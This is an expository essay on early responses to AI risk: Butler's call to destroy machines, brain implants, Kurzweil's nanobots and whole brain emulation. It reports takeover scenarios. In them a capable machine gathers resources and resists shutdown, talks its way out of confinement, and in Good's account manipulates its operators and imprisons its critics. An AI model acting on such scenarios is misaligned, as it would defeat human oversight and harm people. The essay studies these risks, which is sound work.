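# Relinquishment, human-machine merger and regulation as responses to AI risk before 2015

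## The danger as it was seen before 2000, and the remedies outside machine design

Relinquishment, human-machine merger and regulation are three responses that people proposed before 2015 to the fear that advanced machines would one day take control from humans or wipe them out. Supporters of relinquishment wanted to stop the dangerous research, supporters of merger hoped that humans would keep up with the machines by joining with them, and supporters of regulation wanted governments to control the work. All three leave the machine's design alone, whereas most AI safety research today tries to make the machine itself behave well.

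The fear is older than the electronic computer, and the people who first wrote it down did not all fear the same thing.

### What kind of machine, and why indifference is enough

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the proposals made up to then, contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which may beat people at chess or arithmetic but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. The survey adds that the boundary may not be so clear. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. The prospect of such an explosion is the usual reason for thinking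 that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly, though AGI could in principle arrive without one if machines turned out to be hard to improve.

A powerful machine can do great harm without being hostile. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine far more capable than its owner would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because extra resources help with almost any goal and a machine that is off cannot pursue its goal. It would do this with no regard for who is in the way. Sotala and Yampolskiy take this reasoning from the researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's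 summary, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Telling the machine to care about people does not obviously solve the problem, because a machine built to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply.

That is the argument in the form it took in the 2000s. Earlier writers came to similar worries by other routes.

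### From Butler to Vinge

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and the animal. He argued that machines had advanced, from the lever to the engines of a great steamship, much faster than plants or animals had ever changed, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped species. People were also steadily giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day serve machines as intellect serves us, and he concluded that humans were making their own successors.

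Butler predicted that machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, rather than kill them. The machines would treat people well because they would need humans to feed and repair them and to build their offspring. Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and people have every reason to give them that ability.

His remedy was war to the death, with every machine destroyed at once. He said that any objection that this was impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun. Treating the objection as proof is a rhetorical trap, but he had a real point, since the longer people wait, the more they depend on the machines they would have to destroy. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the danger, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012), lists the letter first and labels its advice relinquishment.

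It is unclear how seriously Butler meant his call for war on machines, and it would be a mistake to read it as his settled programme. In a footnote to the letter, he identifies a vestigial organ on his tobacco pipe. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the war has already happened. A professor's book on the coming supremacy of machines convinced the people of a hidden country to destroy all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years and to forbid any further invention. They arrived at the figure "after a series of compromises", a joke about a problem that every later ban would have to face, which is where to draw the line. The ban in the novel holds so well that the law can be lenient with a stranger who arrives carrying a watch. Butler also recalled a second newspaper article, published soon after the first, that treated machines from a different point of view, and he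 used that in the book too.

In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing, citing Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon*, expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. He was vague about how this would happen. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention that people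 ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first steps follow from the definition, but an "explosion" does not. A machine that is better than people at design will produce a better design, but the definition doesn't settle how much better, or whether the next improvement will come as easily. If each step is harder than the last, progress could slow or stall. Good (1962) had earlier sketched how the process might start. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and with a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. The sketch illustrates the idea but doesn't show that the later steps would be quick. Good was also wrong to think it more likely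 than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good opened his paper, the classic statement of the intelligence explosion, by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His advice was directly opposed to Butler's.

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. After that, the new minds would set the pace of progress, and existing models of the future would stop working. He called this point the Singularity. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans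 are the tools of rabbits. He thought humans might go extinct, and that this was perhaps not the most frightening possibility.

He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. A minority at a 1992 workshop on machine thought suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day might be up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and hardware would level off before anything "woke up". But he argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

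In a 1966 passage that lukeprog reproduces, a writer named Cade had already argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the rest, and that this alone guaranteed that somebody would build one. Vinge's version of the argument is more general, and it became the standard objection to relinquishment.

Vinge argues in only a few lines that a ban would fail, and he tests the argument against no actual ban. The only prohibition he mentions is the fictional law against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, part of a revolt whose name, as Sci Phi Journal notes, alludes to Butler. His claim that governments in deadly fear of a machine would race to have it first is also odd, because a machine that ends the human era would not benefit the country that builds it. The argument is stronger when applied to one advance in automation at a time. No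 single advance looks like the fatal one, each brings benefits, and a government that stops early accepts a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger. This shows that a ban by one country alone would put that country at a disadvantage and probably be futile. It does not show that a ban must fail if all the serious competitors accepted it and could verify it, though Vinge clearly believed that such a ban would fail too.

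He applied the same reasoning to building safe rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. The remaining option was to influence the starting conditions. He had some hope, and later some doubt, about amplifying human intelligence instead of building separate minds.

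### Takeover and drift

Butler's and Vinge's accounts both end with machines in charge, but they reach that outcome in different ways. Later writers often conflate the two, but Sotala and Yampolskiy treat them as separate arguments for catastrophic risk.

One danger is a slow drift into dependence. Machines replace people in one job after another because they are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and they come to make more of the decisions. Over time, people find it harder to do without them, even if the machines stop being subservient. This can happen without machines rebelling or people deciding to hand over power. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, explicitly denies that either is needed in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Butler's letter is mostly about this drift, and his evidence is that more men every day spend their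 lives tending machines.

The other is a sudden takeover, in which machines become far more numerous or more intelligent in a short time. This could happen because a conceptual breakthrough lets them run on much less hardware, because fast machines develop still faster hardware, or because they cross a threshold beyond which they can rapidly improve their own software. Once one such machine exists, it is easy to copy. Good's intelligence explosion is an example of a sudden takeover, and so is Vinge's Singularity, which he expected to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

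Wiener mixes the idea of gradual drift with that of an abrupt break. He said that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines grew more efficient, which sounds like drift. But he worried most that a machine might act so fast that people would not learn they should have switched it off until it was too late. Vinge also mixes the two. He forecasts an abrupt break, but his case against prohibition rests on the steady commercial and military incentives for ordinary automation.

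The two fears also rest on different kinds of evidence. In the 1990s, people could see offices and factories coming to rely on computers, though this reliance fell far short of a loss of control. Nobody could then observe a machine improving itself in the way Good described, so the case for a takeover depended almost entirely on argument.

The remedies depend on whether the danger is a sudden jump or a drift. A law to prevent a jump might target the few projects that could cause it. No such project causes drift, so a ban would have to cover useful everyday machinery, which is presumably why Butler's war spares no machine. Merging with machines would help against a jump only if it happened in time. There may be enough time for it if the danger is drift, but a person who cannot think without an implant is hardly less dependent on machines.

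### Remedies inside and outside the machine

The remedy within machine design, giving the machine safe goals, is nearly as old as the computer. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought that an intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Wiener wrote a year later that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He doubted that obedience could be the whole answer, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. By 1970 Good was explaining why an off switch would not be enough. In the text that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, has them paid well, replaces them with robots, and has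 its critics ridiculed and if necessary imprisoned. Good therefore advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one does with politicians.

Remedies outside machine design leave the machine's goals as they are. They change whether anyone builds the machine, who may build it and on what conditions, or what humans have become by the time it arrives. Some proposals blur this boundary. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2005) called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, which would use law to control design. Confinement, which Vinge thought hopeless, restrains a finished machine from outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy class such constraints separately, between societal proposals and internal design.

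Relinquishment means giving up a technology or line of research because it is too dangerous, and "broad" relinquishment means giving up whole fields. Merger means joining humans with machines so that humans would keep up with them. The possible methods range from brain implants to uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Regulation lets the work continue under public control, through measures such as licences, inspections, review boards and treaties. Strict regulation overlaps with relinquishment, since a regulator may prohibit some projects.

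The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that people would go to war over whether to build godlike machines. His prediction bears on relinquishment, merger and regulation alike. If he was right, some people would be willing to fight a ban, those who merged with machines would be a party to the conflict, and a government that tried to regulate the work would have to keep the peace between camps that each believed the survival of something priceless was at stake.

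## Keeping pace with machines through brain implants, from the 1960s

Some people who hoped to merge with machines wanted to upload their minds and leave the body behind. Others wanted to keep their bodies and add to them, first with mechanical parts and later with electronics connected to the brain.

Cade argued in 1966 that some nation was bound to build a superior machine. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also speculated that people could merge with machines gradually, by replacing body parts with mechanical components. This would be a remedy only if the replacement extended to the brain, since an artificial heart or limb doesn't help anyone outthink a machine. Peter Turney (1991) proposed linking an AGI directly to a human brain so that the two would meld into one entity. Unlike the machines that Cade's people would have to keep up with, Turney's AGI would be part of a person, and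 the hope was presumably that it would then have no interests of its own to pursue against anyone.

### Vinge's intelligence amplification

Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity contains a much fuller proposal, which he called intelligence amplification. It means using computers to raise human ability, as an alternative to building separate machine minds. Most of what Vinge proposed needed no surgery. He counted every improvement in people's ability to access information and pass it on as a gain in intelligence. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

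He expected this road to superhuman intelligence to be much easier than AI. The hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what those abilities are and then recreating them all in machines. He wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces could lead to something as profound as AI, though he did not want less money for AI research. He listed projects that would advance this work. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer. Decision-support software could take guidance from its user as well as give it. Local networks could make a group more effective than its members. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

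Chess was a good test of the idea. For some years after computers overtook the best human players, a competent player with a laptop could still beat far more powerful machines playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner could add little. A team's advantage over the machine alone can evidently be temporary, though people may stay useful for longer in work that is broader and messier than chess.

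Vinge put direct links to the brain last on his list. He thought a link with a low data rate might work without precise targeting, because the brain is good at learning. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing pathways would be much harder still. Vinge wrote that inserting a grid of receivers into an already formed brain would certainly not be enough, so perhaps the grid should be in place while the brain is forming, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

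### Warwick's two implants

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, tried connecting himself to a machine. He had warned in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines might come to dominate people, and he saw becoming a cyborg, part human and part machine, as a way to enhance humans.

In August 1998 a doctor put a small radio transponder under the skin of Warwick's forearm, where it stayed for nine days. It transmitted an identifying signal, and computers in his department opened doors and switched on lights as he approached. The device had no contact with his nervous system, and a badge in his pocket could have done the same job.

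The second implant connected his nervous system to a computer. In March 2002 surgeons in Oxford inserted an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve of his left arm, where it stayed for about three months. The array picked up nerve signals when he moved his hand, and the computer used them to control a robotic hand and an electric wheelchair. It could also stimulate the nerve, so that he felt signals from the machine. His wife, Irena, had electrodes put into her arm, and the two exchanged simple pulses between their nervous systems.

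Warwick had shown that a healthy person's nerves and a computer could exchange signals in both directions. However, the electrodes were in his arm, and the experiment did not make him more intelligent. It therefore offers evidence about whether people can build the connection needed for merger, but almost none about how much they would gain from it.

### Hawking's interview and Kurzweil's nanobots

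The idea reached newspaper readers in garbled form in September 2001. The German magazine *Focus* had asked the physicist Stephen Hawking which was more likely to follow mankind, robots with superior intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. In *Hawking: it's time for GM people*, Severin Carrell (2001) led his report for *The Independent* with the claim that humans should be genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them, and mentioned links between brain and computer only as an alternative.

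Staff at KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, then asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001) sent them to an internet mailing list in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would improve the human race slowly, because people must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He said people urgently needed to develop direct connections to the brain, so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

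Angelica thought that something had been lost in translation from English to German and back, but that may not fully explain the discrepancy. Carrell also quotes Hawking as saying that people should take the genetic route "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", and Hawking's own text, as Angelica gives it, has no such sentence. The text Hawking supplied presents brain links as the urgent remedy.

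In the 18 years that one engineered generation needs to grow up, computers that double in power every 18 months double twelve times, becoming about 4,000 times more powerful.

Kurzweil had already responded to the garbled version of Hawking's remarks in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He called the genetic engineering proposal unrealistic because machines would pass human level before the first engineered children grew up. He argued that gene therapy for adults would not help either, because a brain built from DNA will always be slow and limited compared with a machine. He agreed with Hawking about direct links between brains and computers, which he had recommended for years and described in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

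His preferred method was the nanobot, a robot small enough to work among the neurons of the brain. Nanobots would need no surgery, and people could reprogram them. They would communicate wirelessly with neurons and with one another at a huge number of points, whereas an ordinary implant reaches one or a few. They would provide virtual reality involving all the senses and, more importantly for keeping pace with machines, add many trillions of connections to the brain's roughly hundred trillion. By 2005 he had set out a sequence, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise as brain–computer interfaces, then nanobots in the brain, then uploading and a radical increase in intelligence.

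Kurzweil argued that brain implants were feasible because researchers had already made electronics communicate with living neurons. That is very far from trillions of machine-made connections inside a working brain, and he relied on extrapolating the growth of computing to argue that such a system was possible.

All these people relied on roughly the same argument, which has three premises:

1. Advanced machines are dangerous because they will be far more capable than people.
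2. A link between brain and machine can give people comparable abilities, and can do so in time.
3. The being that results will still have human values.

If these premises are all true, nobody has to stop the research or work out how to give a machine safe goals, because people will have the most capable minds in the world. But each is open to serious doubt.

### Is the gap in ability the danger?

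Sotala and Yampolskiy grant that, in principle, gains in machine ability would not be a problem if humans could improve themselves to the same level. But they argue that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans. A machine mind can multiply quickly by copying, and a large population of copies would have economic and political influence. Copies with a similar design might also coordinate better than people do. An implant doesn't let people multiply quickly or coordinate as copies might. Somebody still has to raise and educate each new person, and only people who give up their bodies could copy their whole minds.

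Equal ability would not remove the conflict of interest either. A machine indifferent to people would still have uses for resources they need, and two sides of equal strength can fight. Parity would give people a better chance of defending themselves, but it would fall well short of making them safe.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He had hoped that intelligence amplification would yield some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity, but after reviewing his proposals he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options.

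The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly feared that the rich would get opportunities that the rest of humanity lacked. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that such technologies quickly become almost free. This is a fair answer for the long run, and computers have followed the pattern, but it is less reassuring about the years when only a few people have the device. If greater intelligence helps people get still more of it, the early owners might be impossible to catch by the time everyone else can afford the device.

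Sotala and Yampolskiy note that enhancing people's general ability to solve problems would also make dangerous technologies easier to develop, and that it may therefore be necessary to improve people's morals along with their intellects. Yudkowsky asked how much damage an evil augmented human could do, and in particular whether such a person would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI, the kind of machine that enhancement was meant to guard against.

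### Can a link close it in time?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that brain implants would do much for healthy people. He cited medical risks, including infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Severely disabled patients may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom thought people could get most of the benefits of implants more cheaply and safely by using computers outside the body.

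The eye is his best example. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a large visual cortex devoted to extracting meaning from them. The fastest link Vinge described would have used the optic nerve, which already carries information from an ordinary screen, so an implant there would give a sighted person very little.

People are also not held back by the supply of information. *SRG 4*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that brains are probably "bottlenecked in other ways anyway". Someone who receives a library in one second still has to think about it at the usual speed. Direct transfer between brains has a further problem, because each brain represents concepts in its own format.

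To speed up thought, engineers would have to upgrade the parts of the brain that make sense of the input, which is nearly the whole brain. Bostrom argued that a prosthesis for the whole brain would be an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one could house it outside the body and avoid the surgery.

One reply is that Bostrom's figure is for how fast information enters the brain, and information leaves it much more slowly, through the fingers or the voice. A link that read intentions directly could let people direct machines faster. I think this reply is correct but limited.

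but faster output does not speed up the thinking behind it. The other reply is Kurzweil's. His nanobots would add new connections as well as a channel, and so would increase the brain's capacity to think. That meets the objection about bottlenecks, but only by building much of a machine mind inside the skull, which is where Bostrom said the idea would lead.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, doubted that brain enhancement would produce superintelligence before AI did. He compared enhancement to upgrading a living bird into a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but enlarging a bird to that size while keeping it alive and able to fly is harder. Anyone who understood flight well enough to do it could build the aeroplane first. Similarly, he argued, people who understood the brain well enough to make it superintelligent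 would already know enough to build an AI.

He aimed the analogy at a deliberately extreme case, in which people scan a brain into a computer and then upgrade it. The analogy is weaker against a modest implant, which engineers can build without understanding the whole brain. Yudkowsky argued that modest enhancement would not achieve enough, because raising an average person to an IQ of 140 gives the world nothing it lacks, and the same effort might be better spent on finding someone who is already extremely smart.

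The analogy also leaves out the reason for merging. Supporters of merger care most about what happens to humans, who correspond to the bird, while an airline has no such concern for birds. Still, if machine intelligence arrives before merger is possible, their preference won't change that order.

Yudkowsky was open to enhancement. A reader's comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes him as saying in December 2002 that he wanted organisations to pursue it. He offered them his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the US drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was giving it enough attention and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". In the 2008 chapter, he said he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer technique that was powerful enough to matter. He objected to waiting for one because a plan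 that depends on enhanced humans fails catastrophically if AI arrives first.

### What would be left of the person?

Even if the link works and arrives in time, only the machine part of the mind can keep growing. If that part starts with the capacity of one brain and doubles every 18 months, the rate Hawking gave for computers, the biological brain will supply less than a thousandth of the total capacity after 15 years and less than a millionth after 30.

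De Garis estimated a far greater gap between brain and machine in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper. He extrapolated to computers that store one bit per atom and estimated that a handheld artilect, his word for a godlike machine, could process bits 10^24 times as fast as a human brain. He therefore thought merging the two would be pointless, since the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine.

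Kurzweil conceded most of this in his reply to Hawking, writing that even nanobot links would keep pace with AI only "for a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he expected the hybrid brain to become more than 99.999% nonbiological, with the biological portion "pretty trivial".

Processing speed is a poor measure of which part of a system is in control, though. A small part can set the goals for a much larger one, and de Garis himself noted that raw speed would not make a machine intelligent. But a machine part that needs the brain's approval can work only as fast as the brain, while a rival with no brain attached has no such limit. People could keep the biological part in control and fall behind, or let the machine part run ahead and keep pace but become something else. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because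 the changes that would best close the gap in ability are also the ones most likely to alter the person.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy draw on Sotala's work with Harri Valpola to argue that the outcome depends on how people extend the brain. An extension that had the same basic architecture as the brain and integrated with it gradually might leave a person roughly human, with their original values. Connecting the brain to very different programs could change how the original brain worked. This argument is a good answer to the claim that any large extension must erase the person, but a weaker answer to the problem of competition, since people who insist on brain-like extensions give up whatever advantages other designs have. Sotala and Valpola also described a stranger possibility, in which artificial connections join several brains in the way the two hemispheres of one brain are joined,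 until most humans are no longer distinct individuals.

Implants might also change the people who used them. Warwick, the most committed experimenter, wrote of "cyborg values" that could differ from ordinary human ones. Bostrom speculated that people might hand over so many skills to unconscious external modules that they would stop experiencing anything, and that they would outcompete those who refused. Yudkowsky worried that modifying the brain could threaten sanity, because the brain did not evolve to be modified and even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can cause severe mental illness. Joy doubted that people who transferred themselves into their technology would still be human.

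Kurzweil defended his position by defining humanity more broadly. He argued that machine intelligence derives from human intelligence, so a mostly nonbiological mind is the next step of a single "human-machine civilization". But descent from humans does not guarantee human values. Kurzweil said only that people could shape the future to reflect their values if they could agree on what those were.

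Some people did not want human values to survive unchanged. J. R. Molloy (2001), answering Angelica's message three days after the attacks of September 11, objected that adding to human intelligence would strengthen the kind of mind that had carried them out, and wanted a pure intelligence with other values instead. De Garis's Cyborgs, the people in his forecast who add machine components to their brains, want above all to become gods. Some of them hope to prevent a war by turning everyone into artilects, but he expected their presence to bring it closer, because opponents of artilects would see little difference between Cyborgs and artilects.

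### The implants of the 2020s

Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, took up the merger argument almost unchanged. When Musk presented its technology in 2019, he said the long-term aim was a kind of symbiosis with artificial intelligence. The company's human trials have had a medical purpose. In January 2024 surgeons implanted its device, which has 1,024 electrodes, in a man paralysed by a diving accident. He learned to move a computer cursor by thought and play games with it. The company reported that he reached about 8 bits per second on a test of cursor control, less than a tenth of the rate that Vinge had thought useful for stroke patients. By September 2025 the company reported twelve recipients.

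Implants that decode speech have done more. In 2023 a team at Stanford University turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words per minute, well below the speed of ordinary conversation. These are large gains for people who have lost movement or speech, but none of these devices gave its user an ability that a healthy person with a keyboard lacks. This fits Bostrom's expectation that therapy would come long before enhancement.

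Yudkowsky has become more hopeful about enhancement, though by biological means and for a different purpose. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares write that they have talked to biotechnology researchers and that enhancing human intelligence seems possible. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not. These people would need to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, but would not need to match one. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop while such people grow up and do this work.

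## Uploading human minds before machines overtake them, from 1988

An implant leaves a person limited by the speed of the biological brain, and uploading would remove that limit. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thought that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it and run the result on a computer.

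Some advocates of uploading hoped only to keep up with the machines. Others hoped that fast uploaded minds would exist before any artificial ones and would then work out how to build AI safely.

### Moravec's operation

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), described an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue with the program's output, and if the program is good the patient notices no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the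 skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient opens their eyes in a new body of their choice.

The new mind would have a speed control, which the patient could turn up to think a thousand times faster. It could also copy itself and keep backups. Moravec expected such people to alter themselves quickly, for example to delay boredom, because at that speed a month would feel like most of a century. In the long run they would trade so many memories and skills that the idea of a separate person would lose its present meaning.

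Moravec was disappointed by the thought of a very long life spent "staring stupidly" at ultra-intelligent machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help, because it could produce only a second-rate robot, still built from protein and slow neurons. He did not offer uploading as protection against dangerous machines. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He welcomed this and thought of the machines as humanity's children.

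### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, thought uploading might turn out to be easier than AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the programming language can port a program without knowing how it works. Similarly, engineers who understood single synapses and cells well enough could copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence.

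After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the requirements for uploading in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They preferred "emulation" to "simulation" because the software would reproduce the brain's inner workings, while a simulation may reproduce only the outward results.

Technicians would start by preserving the brain, cutting it into sections and imaging each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across or less, so most people at the workshop thought each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

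Software would then have to turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each cell from one section to the next, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating how each part behaves. The last step is especially hard because an image of dead tissue shows a synapse's structure but gives only indirect evidence of how it worked.

Finally, a computer would run the model along with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the mind had something to sense and act on. The body and surroundings would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

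The plan assumes that below some level of detail the finer workings of the brain stop mattering. Engineers can emulate an old computer by copying its logic, without tracking the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids have no such convenient level, and if brains have none either, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Nobody knew which level would be enough for a brain, and the cost depends enormously on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a machine costing $1 million would be powerful enough, assuming that computers kept improving at the rates of the time:

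| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year, if prices follow supercomputers | Year, if prices follow ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

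Most participants expected the answer to lie in the first three rows. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the second row is enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower trend, that would require a billion-dollar project, which would move the date from 2068 to about 2049. They called their numbers "quite debatable", but a tenfold error would move a date by only about five years. The dates are for computing alone, and scanning or modelling could easily take longer.

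The workshop set aside whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person. The argument about AI risk can mostly do the same, because it depends on how the upload behaves. But it requires a faithful copy of a particular person, because running a generic human mind at high speed would be much less reassuring than running a copy of someone people already had reason to trust.

### Why start from a human mind

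In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that most large-scale changes to the world would kill us, so the designers of a powerful new mind would have to hit a very small target. An emulation would start with human values, and people know roughly what humans are like, so they could prepare many of the safeguards before the technology existed. Salamon admitted that this also had downsides, and illustrated them with a picture of marching soldiers.

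The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) argued in *Embracing competitive developments* that competition and natural selection operate everywhere, so a thinking being needs above all a consistent drive to survive. In his 2012 book chapter, *Embracing Competitive Balance*, he compared uploading with attempts to design a friendly AI. He thought that a safe design would need more global cooperation than people could realistically achieve, and that nobody knew how to produce one anyway. He also thought it contradictory to want a machine that learns and adapts but keeps one unchangeable goal. He argued that uploading, by contrast, could be divided into definite research projects and would preserve something like the present balance among many human minds of comparable power.

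Koene was right that nobody knew how to build a friendly AI, but his charge of contradiction is less convincing. A chess program can learn to play far better without changing its aim of winning, though a more general mind's aims may be harder to keep fixed. His starting point is also a problem for his own proposal, because if the minds that last are the ones with the strongest drive to survive, the uploads that prevail may not be the ones whose values people wanted to preserve.

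### A research team with four thousand years

The most direct use of uploading against AI risk would be to upload trusted researchers and run them fast, so that they could solve the safety problem before anyone built a dangerous machine. Salamon took the atomic bomb as her example, because the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If a project with a similar lead got to emulation first and ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years to design careful safety measures, or four hundred years at a hundred times human speed. Safety work takes time, so the less careful competitor usually wins an arms race, but this team would have more than enough time for it.

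Researchers running a thousand times faster would have more time to think, but every computer would seem a thousand times slower to them. Salamon counted this as an advantage, since they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But they would also wait a very long time for results. Four thousand years would help a great deal if the problem is mostly theoretical, but much less if it requires many trials with large AI systems.

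Hanson also suspected that an upload might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. The project could restart its uploaded researchers from backups, but they would then have to learn everything again from their own notes.

A more serious objection is that a group able to do four thousand years of work in four could use the time to take over the world. Salamon acknowledged that a single clan of uploads might do this by economic means or by hacking. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explained why its rule might also be unusually stable. An organisation could save an emulation in a particular state, put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and then run as many copies as it liked. After a short period of work it would delete each copy and start a fresh one, before experience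 could change the copy's loyalties. Billions of these copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, which could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

The objection is hard to answer because the same procedure would make it possible to trust the research team. Whoever runs the tests can confirm that a team is loyal, but also chooses what it is loyal to.

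Shulman also suggested, more hopefully, that uploaded minds might make a treaty limiting dangerous technology enforceable. Two countries that distrust each other could send out joint teams of uploaded inspectors, some loyal to each side, and regularly return them to a saved state so that they could not carry off secrets.

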